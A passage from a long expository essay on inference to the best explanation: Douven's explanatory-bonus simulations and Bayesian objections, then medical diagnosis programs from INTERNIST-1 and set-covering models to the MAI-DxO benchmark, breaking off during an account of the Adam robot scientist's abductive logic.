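Over longer runs of up to 1,000 tosses, the reasoner with the bonus was usually more accurate than the one using Bayes' rule. But it won by small margins and lost by large ones, so Bayes' rule did better on average. Douven's *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (2020) likewise reports that, in the earlier work, explanation-based rules tended to reach the truth fastest, while Bayes' rule was somewhat more accurate on average. A review of Douven's 2022 book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes simulations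 of a variant in which the reasoner applies Bayes' rule first, then adds the bonus and lowers the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1.

Douven thinks it can be reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Richard Pettigrew, who defends Bayes' rule, compares this to choosing a drug that helps slightly in two cases out of three and does terrible harm in the third. He also doubts that the speed test measures anything valuable. A reasoner could ignore the first nine tosses, become certain after the tenth that the bias matches the share of heads so far, and never change their mind. This rule is obviously terrible, but if the reasoner ever finds the truth, they find it at the tenth toss, so they would beat both of Douven's reasoners on speed.

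Before Pettigrew wrote, Douven had argued that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation, and that people can adjust the bonus to suit it, whereas Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust. That would matter to a doctor who has to act quickly. But the doctor can also keep Bayes' rule and act at a lower probability than 0.9, which doesn't hide the remaining uncertainty as raising the probability itself does. If naming the right bias wins a point and naming a wrong one loses a point, for example, the threshold for answering should be 0.5.

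Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers got a better result for the bonus in 2017 by testing it in groups. Each member tossed a separate coin with the same bias, then averaged their probabilities with those of members who roughly agreed with them. For most biases, groups with a suitable bonus were more accurate on average than groups that used Bayes' rule. Pettigrew objects that averaging is not Bayesian. A consistent Bayesian would treat the other members' probabilities as evidence about the tosses they had seen. He is right that the groups that used Bayes' rule were not fully Bayesian, because they also averaged.

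The simulations are weak evidence about the kind of inference that led Le Verrier to Vulcan. The eleven hypotheses are supplied in advance and always include the true bias, so the problem of the bad lot never arises, and every likelihood is known exactly. The bonus rewards fit alone, since no bias is simpler than another or offers a better mechanism. The simulations therefore cannot show whether explanations that are lovely in Lipton's sense tend to be true.

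### A sure loss

Van Fraassen had argued in 1989 that a rule like Douven's is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule and irrational if it doesn't, because a clever bookmaker could then take money from anyone who followed it. He learned the argument from the philosopher David Lewis.

Here is how it works for the coin. The bookmaker knows that the reasoner uses a bonus of 0.1 and offers three deals.

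1. Before the toss, the bookmaker pays the reasoner £18.18 for a ticket that is worth £100 if the coin always lands heads. They cancel this deal if the toss is tails.
2. The reasoner also bets £6.82 on heads at even odds.
3. If the toss is heads, the bookmaker sells the reasoner an identical ticket for £31.82.

Each deal is fair by the reasoner's own probabilities at the time. If the toss is heads, the two tickets cancel out, but the reasoner has lost £13.64 on them and won £6.82 on the side bet. If the toss is tails, the reasoner loses the side bet. Either way they are £6.82 worse off. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would pay only £18.18 in the third deal, and the bookmaker would gain nothing.

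Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet has an expected value of zero for the person who takes it, but together the bets guarantee a loss.

Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a gain in one respect, such as finding the truth sooner, may justify a loss in another. Few scientists deal with bookmakers who know their updating rules. Douven argued in 1999 that people should judge a rule together with the other rules someone follows, including rules for accepting bets, since a reasoner who looks ahead could refuse the third deal.

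Refusing does not help much, though. After heads, the reasoner has £25 and will owe £100 if the coin always lands heads, which they now think is 32 per cent probable. By their own figures, they expect to lose £6.82 whether or not they buy the second ticket, so they should buy it if the bookmaker lowers the price by even a penny.

Pettigrew thinks the betting argument is weak on its own, because hardly anyone will ever face exactly these bets. He relies instead on theorems that cover all decisions. If you will choose by your updated probabilities, then no other rule has a better expected outcome than Bayes' rule, calculated with your present probabilities. The same is true of expected accuracy, measured by the Brier score and many others. A stronger theorem shows that if you combine a prior with any other rule, some different prior combined with Bayes' rule would have a better total accuracy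 score however the world turned out.

These theorems are harder to answer than the bookmaker argument. They do not contradict Douven's results, since a rule can win more often and still do worse on average. They also assume that the reasoner has a prior over a complete list of hypotheses, which astronomers lacked in 1859.

### Explanations at two levels

Nevin Climenhaga made a different objection in 2017. People often explain one fact at several levels, and he argued that a bonus at each level can produce probabilities that contradict one another at a single moment. His objection doesn't depend on bets or long runs.

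The coin gives a simple case. After one head, the reasoner with the bonus gives "always heads" a probability of 0.32. Now suppose they ask instead whether the coin has the same face on both sides, so that its bias is 0 or 1, or two different faces. Both answers give the head a likelihood of 0.5, so they share the bonus, and "the same face on both sides" gets

(2/11 × 0.5 + 0.05) / 0.6 ≈ 0.23

The reasoner now thinks the coin is more likely to have two heads than to have either two heads or two tails. That can't be right, because the second possibility includes the first.

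De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, avoid this kind of contradiction by convention, scoring only the most specific hypotheses and adding up the results for broader ones. But the probabilities then depend on which hypotheses someone chose to treat as basic. That choice is easy for a coin with eleven possible biases, but much harder for a disease that a doctor can explain by an infection, a weak immune system, or bad housing.

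### Does explaining add any evidence?

In 2013 William Roche and Elliott Sober argued that explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant. Suppose you know that the coin landed heads and how probable each hypothesis made that result. They argued that learning that "always heads" would, if true, explain the result should not change your probabilities. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, so that later evidence shifts it less, even if the explanation doesn't change the probability itself.

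Roche and Sober seem right about the coin, where the likelihoods contain everything relevant. Their argument matters less when nobody knows the likelihoods. In such cases, compatibilists such as Jonathan Weisberg and Finnur Dellsén follow Lipton and use explanation to guide their choice of priors and likelihoods, then apply Bayes' rule.

A Bayesian can choose a prior that gives the same results as Douven's bonus after a single toss. One who starts with 0.16 for each of "always heads" and "always tails", and 0.076 for each of the other nine biases, also gives "always heads" a probability of 0.32 after one head. If the next toss is tails, this Bayesian gives the fair coin 0.15, while someone who uses the bonus gives it 0.39. A prior can express a preference for some kinds of explanation, but it is set once, before the first toss, whereas the bonus is added after every toss.

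The compatibilists still have to say what priors explanations should get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a neighbour who gives the best explanations even higher priors than you do, for no reason, should now lower them. Weisberg starts from the principle of indifference, under which people should give rival hypotheses equal priors if they have no reason to prefer one. But people can divide up the possibilities in different ways. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gets a prior of 1/11 if you count eleven possible biases, and 1/3 if you count "fair", "favours heads" and "favours tails". Weisberg suggests using explanatory considerations to choose between such divisions, though he admits that the proposal is still limited.

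Dellsén and others make a more modest claim, that explanation is a rule of thumb for people who could otherwise only guess at the probabilities. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) reviews many subtly different accounts, most of them inspired by the slogan "inference to the best explanation". The modest claim is the most convincing of those considered here. It explains why Le Verrier could reason sensibly without numbers and doesn't require anyone to break Bayes' rule when numbers are available.

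### How people update

People do seem to let explanations affect their probabilities, whether or not they should. In research that Douven describes, mock jurors were more inclined to find a defendant guilty when they heard the evidence in an order that made it easy to build a story of the crime.

Douven and Schupbach looked for the effect in an experiment Schupbach had run with 26 people. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a fair coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it one at a time without replacement. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the balls drawn so far and said how likely it was that the experimenter had chosen urn A.

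The correct Bayesian probabilities accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in people's answers about urn A. When Douven and Schupbach added people's ratings of the two explanations as predictors, the figure rose to 90 per cent. This is good evidence that people don't simply report the Bayesian answer, but weaker evidence that explanations caused the difference, because someone who overestimates the chance of urn A for any other reason will probably also rate it as a better explanation.

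Douven and Schupbach also replaced the ratings with computed scores, and the predictions were again better than the purely Bayesian ones. One of the best scores was based on a measure by the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E). By Bayes' rule this ratio equals P(H | E) / P(H), and each urn had a prior of a half, so here the score is the logarithm of twice the Bayesian answer. The improvement might mean only that people report probabilities that are more or less extreme than the ones they hold.

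Giving weight to explanations may even help. In a later analysis by Douven, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who did so more tended to be more accurate. But Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Competing Models*, found that when several models could explain the data, the most common way of updating was to give full weight to the one that fitted best and ignore the rest. Biases in how people weighted the models often made them more certain of a conclusion whatever the data were, which can't happen under Bayes' rule.

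### An artificial stock market

De Pretis and colleagues moved the contest from coins to a well-known economic model of a stock market, in which simulated traders follow four strategies. The task was to recover how strongly the followers of one strategy chase trends and how biased their forecasts are. Each of these two numbers had 17 possible values, which gave 289 hypotheses, all with equal priors. The evidence was the average and the spread of the simulated prices over 200 steps.

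They gave each hypothesis credit according to how well it explained the prices, as measured by several different scores. They did not use Douven's bonus, because nothing determines how big it should be and it ignores every explanation except the best. They compared their methods with Bayes' rule in 20 scenarios, combining two versions of the market, five true pairs of numbers and two ways of measuring accuracy. The method based on the product coherence measure did best in 15 scenarios but came last in some of the others. Bayes' rule did best in 3.

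The winning score is P(E | H) × P(H | E). With equal priors this is proportional to the square of the likelihood, so the method gives the same probabilities as applying Bayes' rule twice to the same prices. Counting the evidence twice makes a reasoner more confident, which does the most harm when the sample is unrepresentative. The test left out such samples because, for each true pair, De Pretis and colleagues used the outcome that the pair made most probable instead of drawing the evidence at random.

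All the methods, including Bayes' rule, ranked the same hypothesis first in every case, and differed only in how much probability they gave it. That hypothesis was true for only one of the five pairs. De Pretis and colleagues conclude that sweeping claims for either side are unjustified, and that the real challenge is to test the methods on real-world data.

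## Medical diagnosis by program, from INTERNIST-1 to MAI-DxO

Medical diagnosis was the first large test of abduction by computer. It suits such a test because a biopsy or autopsy often shows later whether a diagnosis was right. But diagnosis is much messier than estimating the bias of a coin, because a patient may have several diseases at once, thousands of findings may matter, and nobody knows most of the likelihoods.

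### Pople's abductive logic

In *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* (1973), Harry Pople of the University of Pittsburgh argued that researchers in artificial intelligence relied too heavily on deduction. He took his account of abduction from Peirce's bean syllogism, in which one infers a case from a rule and a result. One of his examples, from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, was that all people with tuberculosis have bumps and Mr Jones has bumps, so perhaps he has tuberculosis. McCulloch added that doctors usually settle such a question by finding another sign of the disease, not by statistics.

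Many theorem-proving programs of the time worked backwards. To prove C, they looked for a rule such as "if A and B, then C" and then tried to prove A and B. Pople used the same method but read the rules as statements about causes, such as "an inflammation could cause chills". His program starts from each symptom and works back until it reaches a statement that it can't trace further. In a proof, this line of search would fail, but Pople's program keeps the statement as a possible hypothesis.

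Most such hypotheses are useless, and Pople thought the real problem was to generate only those with a reasonable chance of being right. He used a version of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations. The program considers a hypothesis only if at least two of the symptoms lead to it.

Suppose a patient has chills and pain in the upper right abdomen. The chills could come from an inflammatory process in some organ, and the pain could come from a process in an organ located there. The program merges these into one hypothesis, that a single unknown process in a single unknown organ is causing both. It then uses two stored facts, that an abscess is inflammatory and that the liver is in the upper right abdomen, to form the more specific hypothesis of a liver abscess. Another rule links liver disease to jaundice, so the program predicts jaundice. A doctor can check for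 jaundice and enter the result, and the cycle starts again.

This cycle is close to Peirce's mature theory, although the syllogism belongs to his early one. Pople also quoted Peirce's claim that only abduction supplies new ideas, which his program supports less well because someone had already entered the information about abscesses and livers. The program did combine them into a diagnosis that nobody had entered, which is a modest kind of hypothesis generation.

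### How INTERNIST-1 worked

Pople then worked with Jack Myers, a prominent Pittsburgh physician who wanted to put his diagnostic skill into a program. Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that the first versions were designed to imitate his own way of diagnosing, so some people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box". *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program that resulted. Earlier diagnostic programs had dealt with narrow problems such as abdominal pain, but INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and held profiles of more than 500 diseases, with about 3,550 possible findings.

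The program used three kinds of number. The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider a particular disease. The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. The *import*, also from 1 to 5, measures how much the finding needs an explanation in any patient.

In Bayesian terms, the frequency is a rough likelihood. The evoking strength is more like a posterior. It partly includes the prior, because a very rare disease can't be the main cause of a common finding. The team chose the numbers by judgement after reading the literature and consulting experts, since in most cases nobody had published real figures.

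The user first entered the findings the patient had and those the patient was known not to have. For each finding present, the program looked up every disease that could cause it and added them to a master list. It then scored each disease on the list.

| Value | Points for a finding the disease explains (by evoking strength) | Points for an expected finding that is absent (by frequency) | Points for a finding left unexplained (by import) |
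|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient is being scored for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking. The patient has a history of alcoholism (evoking strength 2), spidery blood vessels on the skin (2), jaundice (1) and a fever (0). These findings give the disease 10 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 25 points. The fever adds only 1 point because so many other diseases cause it. Most people with alcoholic hepatitis have a tender upper right abdomen (frequency 4), but this patient doesn't, so the disease loses 15 points. If the patient also has an unrelated finding of import 2, the disease loses another 6 points and ends up with 4.

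Adding up points in this way has a Bayesian justification. Bayesians can multiply the likelihoods of separate findings, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. But this works only if the findings are independent once you know the disease. People with too much conjugated bilirubin in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine as well, and INTERNIST-1 gave full points for both. Miller and colleagues noted that this made the program favour the most common explanation too much.

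The program next had to determine which diseases competed with each other. A patient can have hepatitis and pneumonia together, so evidence for one is no reason to reject the other. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as competitors if one explained every finding in the patient that the other did. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine, a poor appetite and a cough. Hepatitis explains everything except the cough. If a gallstone explains only the jaundice and dark urine, it competes with hepatitis, because adding it to hepatitis explains nothing more. Pneumonia explains the cough, so the patient may have it as well as hepatitis.

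INTERNIST-1 accepted the leading disease if it had no competitors or led the nearest one by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that only one disease can cause. If the lead was between 46 and 89 points, the program asked about findings specific to the leader, to confirm it. If two to four diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked the questions that would spread the scores most. If there were five or more, it asked about findings that patients with those diseases nearly always have, since a few negative answers would rule some of them out.

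INTERNIST-1 asked first about the patient's history, then about the physical examination, and last about laboratory tests. This order is a simple form of Peirce's economy of research. After accepting a disease, the program set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again with the rest. It stopped when only unimportant findings remained.

In one case from 1969, a woman over 55 had jaundice, a swollen abdomen and many other problems. The user entered 50 findings she had and 15 she did not. The program first tried to decide between two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It asked about fatty deposits in the skin and an abnormal kind of red blood cell, among other things, and accepted hepatitis when the answers were no. Hepatitis can lead to fluid in the abdomen and to a brain disturbance called hepatic encephalopathy, so the program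 gave both bonus points and then accepted them too.

INTERNIST-1 therefore followed something very like Harman's rule with a safety margin. It judged a disease by its lead over rivals, not by its score alone, so it could accept one that explained the findings badly if every competitor explained them much worse. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis when contradictory evidence came in later, even though diagnosis is defeasible reasoning.

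### The trial of 1982

Miller and colleagues tested the program on clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each conference, a guest doctor, the discussant, reasons aloud about a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital, and then a pathologist reveals the answer. The program got only the findings that the discussant had. The team went through 42 cases from 1969, a year whose cases it had never used to develop the program, and kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was in the knowledge base. Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

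| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, as first choice on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, as first choice on an unresolved list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program got 25 of the 43 diagnoses, against 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. With so few cases, the gap between the program and the clinicians could easily be chance, but the discussants were clearly better than either. INTERNIST-1 named 11 diseases that patients didn't have, fewer than the 13 that each group of doctors named. In four of the program's five firm mistakes, the discussant was also wrong.

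The choice of cases favoured the program. In more than half of the 42 cases, the answer included a disease missing from the program's knowledge base, so its candidates would have been a bad lot whatever findings were entered. Miller and colleagues acknowledged this, and left those cases out because they thought them an unfair test. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of major diagnoses, so a case with three would be fully covered only about 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). Leaving out the uncovered cases is reasonable for testing the program's reasoning, but a doctor using it on a new patient would have no way of knowing whether that case should be left out too.

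INTERNIST-1's most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it attributed a patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, although low potassium helps to bring on that condition. The program therefore never searched for what had lowered the potassium. Its disease profiles listed causes and effects without distinguishing them, so it could identify that a finding was associated with a disease but not whether the disease explained it.

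INTERNIST-1's knowledge of anatomy and time was also poor. In another case it could not determine whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour instead of pancreatitis. Miller and colleagues judged that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Covering the findings with several diseases

INTERNIST-1 built its answer one disease at a time and never compared whole combinations of diseases. In 1983 James Reggia, Dana Nau and Pearl Wang proposed a more exact account based on the mathematical problem of set covering. Reggia and Yun Peng developed it over the following years.

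In their account, a diagnostic problem consists of a set of disorders, a set of manifestations, a relation linking each disorder to the manifestations it can cause, and the manifestations that this patient actually has. A set of disorders is a *cover* if it can account for all the patient's manifestations, so that each of them has at least one possible cause in the set. An explanation is a cover that is also parsimonious, which could mean several things:

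- A cover is *minimum* if no other cover contains fewer disorders.
- It is *irredundant* if taking away any disorder would leave some manifestation without a cause.
- It is *relevant* if every disorder in it can cause at least one of the patient's manifestations.

In a simplified example, a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. Measles can cause all three, flu can cause the fever and cough, and an allergy can cause the rash.

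| Set of disorders | Cover | Minimum | Irredundant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Flu and allergy | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Measles and flu | yes | no | no | yes |
| Measles and a broken toe | yes | no | no | no |
| Flu | no | – | – | – |

Someone who wants the fewest causes will choose measles. But suppose the prior probabilities are 0.0001 for measles, 0.05 for flu and 0.10 for an allergy, and that flu and allergies occur independently. The prior for having both flu and an allergy is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is 50 times the prior for measles.

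The likelihoods matter too. Peng and Reggia published a probabilistic version in 1987 that gives each link a causal strength *c*, the probability that a disorder produces the manifestation in someone who has the disorder. They ranked a set of disorders S by the product

∏ p_d / (1 − p_d) × ∏ [1 − ∏ (1 − c_dm)]

The first ∏ multiplies together the prior odds of every disorder d in S. The second runs over the manifestations m that the patient has, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one disorder in S causes m. (A further factor lowers the rank of a set that should have caused manifestations the patient lacks, but there are none in this example.)

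If every link has the same strength, the second part is c³ for both measles and flu with an allergy, since each manifestation has exactly one cause in either explanation. The likelihoods cancel, and the pair remains about 50 times as probable as measles (the exact figure is 58, because the formula uses odds to allow for the disorders the patient does not have). The explanation with the fewest causes is therefore far from the most probable one. Philosophers often list simplicity among the explanatory virtues, but counting diseases is a bad way to measure it when some diseases are much rarer than others.

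In an outbreak where 1 per cent of patients have measles, the result reverses and measles alone is the more probable explanation. Different likelihoods can also make the two explanations about equally probable, for example if measles and flu produce their symptoms 90 per cent of the time but an allergy produces a rash only 1.5 per cent of the time.

INTERNIST-1 could not have made this comparison. Measles explains all three findings, so under the program's rule it would compete with flu and with an allergy separately, but the program had no way to weigh it against both together.

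Requiring irredundant covers instead of minimum ones would keep both explanations. It would also rarely exclude the most probable explanation, because adding an unnecessary disorder usually multiplies an explanation's probability by a small prior. But there may be a great many irredundant covers. If a patient has ten findings, and each has three possible causes that it shares with no other finding, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

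### How hard it is to find the best explanation

In 1991 Tom Bylander, Dean Allemang, Michael Tanner and John Josephson worked out which versions of this problem a computer can solve efficiently. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class called NP, which includes many scheduling and packing problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

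*An* explanation is easy to find if disorders never interfere with one another. You start with all the disorders together and go through them one by one, dropping each if the rest still cover the findings. In the example, you start with measles, flu and an allergy. If you try the least probable first, you drop measles, because flu and the allergy still cover everything. You can't drop either of those, so they are the explanation. With 500 disorders this takes only 500 checks. But the answer depends on the order. If you had tried flu first, you would have dropped it, then the allergy, and been left with measles.

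Bylander and colleagues showed that working from the least plausible disorder upwards finds a best explanation, provided that the disorders do not interfere with one another and have a strict order of plausibility, and that explanations are compared by that order alone. Finding the explanation with the fewest disorders, or the one with the highest probability, is NP-hard.

When disorders interfere with each other in certain ways, it is hard even to find out whether any explanation exists. Some disorders exclude each other, as an overactive thyroid excludes an underactive one, so you can't start by assuming all of them. The effects of others cancel out, as when one disease raises blood potassium and another lowers it. A patient with both may have a normal level, so adding a disease to an explanation can make it explain less.

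Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied a more general version in 1995, where the background knowledge is a set of statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if". An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the background knowledge and, together with it, entails the findings. Even checking a proposed explanation can be hard in this version, because the program has to prove that the findings follow.

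| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find one irredundant explanation, if disorders don't interfere | polynomial time |
| Find the explanation with the fewest disorders | NP-hard |
| Find the most probable explanation | NP-hard |
| Decide whether any explanation exists, if disorders can exclude or cancel one another | NP-complete (NP-hard, but a proposed answer is quick to check) |
| Decide whether any explanation exists, if the background knowledge can be any propositional statements | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (apparently harder still, since checking an answer is also hard) |

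Eiter and Gottlob found that a program can quickly determine whether an explanation exists if every rule has the form "if A and B, then C", with no "or" in the conclusion and no statement that two things can't both be true. The program assumes every hypothesis at once and checks whether the findings follow. Allowing statements such as "not both A and B" makes the question NP-complete again.

These results are about the worst case, and most patients' cases are easier. Five hundred diseases form about 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations, which no computer could list, but only about 21 million of these contain up to three diseases, and a modern computer can check them all. Shortcuts become more attractive for combinations of exactly five diseases, which number 255 billion. INTERNIST-1 took this kind of shortcut by settling one disease at a time, and as a result it failed to consider the patient as a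 whole.

Another obstacle was that programs based on probability needed experts to supply detailed probabilities connecting every finding with every disease. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) that this is partly why some of these programs didn't spread widely, even though they had reached expert level in narrow fields such as kidney disease.

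### A panel of five imaginary doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a set of instructions and procedures for using an existing language model. It has no disease profiles or table of evoking strengths. In the 2025 version that Nori and colleagues describe, one model plays five doctors who discuss the case.

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and revises their probabilities after each finding.
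- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between the leading hypotheses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would reveal as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

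After each discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Peirce would have recognised much of this, including the attention to cost. The panel can also drop a diagnosis it has favoured, whereas INTERNIST-1 could not retract one it had accepted.

The team tested the system on 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, from the same series used in the 1982 trial. Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The panel has to get all other information by asking questions and ordering tests. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers only what the panel asks. A third, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or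 5 counts as correct.

The published cases often lacked the result of a test that someone ordered. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the team had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result. The Gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis, so its answers might reveal it. Doctors reviewed 508 of these answers, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

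The benchmark also adds up the cost of each diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, regardless of the number of questions, and test prices come from a list that a large American health system published in 2023. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The language model o3, working without the panel, wrongly diagnosed antibiotic poisoning after ordering a brain scan and other tests for $3,431. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the right diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

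For comparison, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain worked on the 56 most recent cases through the same chat interface, without reference materials.

| 2025 version | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

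Most of the accuracy came from the language model, whose broad medical knowledge put the right disease on the list. A single panel raised o3's score by only about three points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost of diagnosis by 40 per cent, or by nearly 70 per cent when it was given a budget. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across models was 11 points. With a strong model, then, the panel mainly improved the economy of research.

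The models might have seen some of the published cases in training. But most of the 56 recent cases came out after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones, so memorization can't explain much of the result.

*Science* published the study, with new results, in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent of the 304 hard cases correctly. Doctors got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. A version of MAI-DxO that spent less on tests got 81 per cent right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

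The new study also included more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. This partly answers an objection that Nori and colleagues had themselves raised to the 2025 version. The journal picks difficult and instructive cases, so a system might do well on them and still be poor at ordinary medicine. MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, down from 47 on the journal's, mostly because the doctors did better.

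None of the journal's patients was healthy or had only a trivial complaint, so the hard cases can't show how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who has none. That rate matters to family doctors because most of their patients don't have a rare disease, and a system that looks hard for one could harm them through unnecessary tests and treatment.

### How the two trials differ

In 1982 the program did slightly worse than the hospital's doctors and much worse than the discussants. The program tested in 2026 did more than twice as well as doctors on the hard cases. Diagnostic programs have clearly improved a great deal, but the two trials measured different things, so comparing their results doesn't show by how much.

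| | INTERNIST-1, 1982 | MAI-DxO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 19, after the team excluded those with diseases missing from the program | 304 |
| Information at the start | the findings that the discussant had | a short summary |
| What counted as a success | each major diagnosis, 43 in all | the final diagnosis in each case |
| Doctors | the hospital's clinicians and expert discussants | physicians working individually, not specialist teams |
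| Cost of tests | not counted | estimated for every case |

The later test was much harder in one way, because MAI-DxO had to decide which findings to look for. INTERNIST-1 mostly had to choose among explanations of findings that doctors had already gathered and its users had translated into its vocabulary. On this benchmark, failing to think of a disease also leaves the evidence incomplete, because a doctor won't order the test that would reveal it. Nori and colleagues saw this in the weaker language models, which considered too few diseases and saved money by skipping tests they needed.

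The doctors were easier to beat in 2026 than in 1969. The 1969 discussants were experts who were given the findings, and they got 81 per cent of the diagnoses right. The doctors in the 2025 version were family doctors and hospital generalists who spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. In the later study, access to references raised the doctors' score from 22 to 36 per cent, which suggests that the test conditions account for some of the gap. They are unlikely to account for all of it, but nobody has yet compared MAI-DxO with a team of specialists on these cases.

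Both trials also used written cases, in which a single question can bring out a patient's admission about hand sanitizer. Real patients forget things, lie, or describe their symptoms badly. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently.

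## Adam, a robot that proposed and tested gene functions

INTERNIST-1 and MAI-DxO could request tests but not carry them out. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth, in Wales, set out to build what they called a robot scientist, which would form hypotheses, choose experiments, run them with laboratory robots and use the results to choose the next experiments. Their first machine rediscovered the functions of known yeast genes in 2004. Its successor, Adam, found new gene functions, which the team reported in *Science* in 2009.

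### Abduction as a logic program

Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe the project's early reasoning as "a restricted form of Abductive Logic Programming". A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. Antonis Kakas, in an encyclopedia entry on abduction, defines the abductive version by three parts:

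- a theory T, which holds the facts and rules that people already accept;
- a set of permitted assumptions, called abducibles, about matters that T leaves open;
- integrity constraints, which are general statements that must stay true whatever anyone assumes.

As in the version that Eiter and Gottlob studied, an explanation of an observation O is a set D of assumptions, consistent with T, such that

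T ∪ D ⊨ O

which means that T together with D entails O. T and D must also satisfy the constraints. The list of permitted assumptions is essential, because without it an observation could count as its own explanation.

Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues (2014) quote Peirce's schema of 1903 as the informal idea behind this kind of work. The formal definition takes "a matter of course" to mean "entailed", but it avoids Frankfurt's objection because the list of permitted assumptions leaves out irrelevant ones, such as those about the dowager empress of China.

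Here is a small example from yeast. Yeast can't grow without the amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine, which are building blocks of proteins. It makes all three from a substance called chorismate. In simplified form, the theory says that a cell grows if it has all three, that it has whatever its medium supplies or its reactions produce, and that there are four reactions:

1. Chorismate becomes anthranilate, which leads to tryptophan.
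2. Chorismate becomes prephenate.
3. Prephenate becomes phenylpyruvate, which leads to phenylalanine.
4. Prephenate becomes hydroxyphenylpyruvate, which leads to tyrosine.

Each reaction needs its own enzyme, a protein that speeds it up, and the cell can't make an enzyme without the gene for it. The program treats anything it can't derive as false, so if it finds no route to tyrosine, it concludes that the cell doesn't grow.

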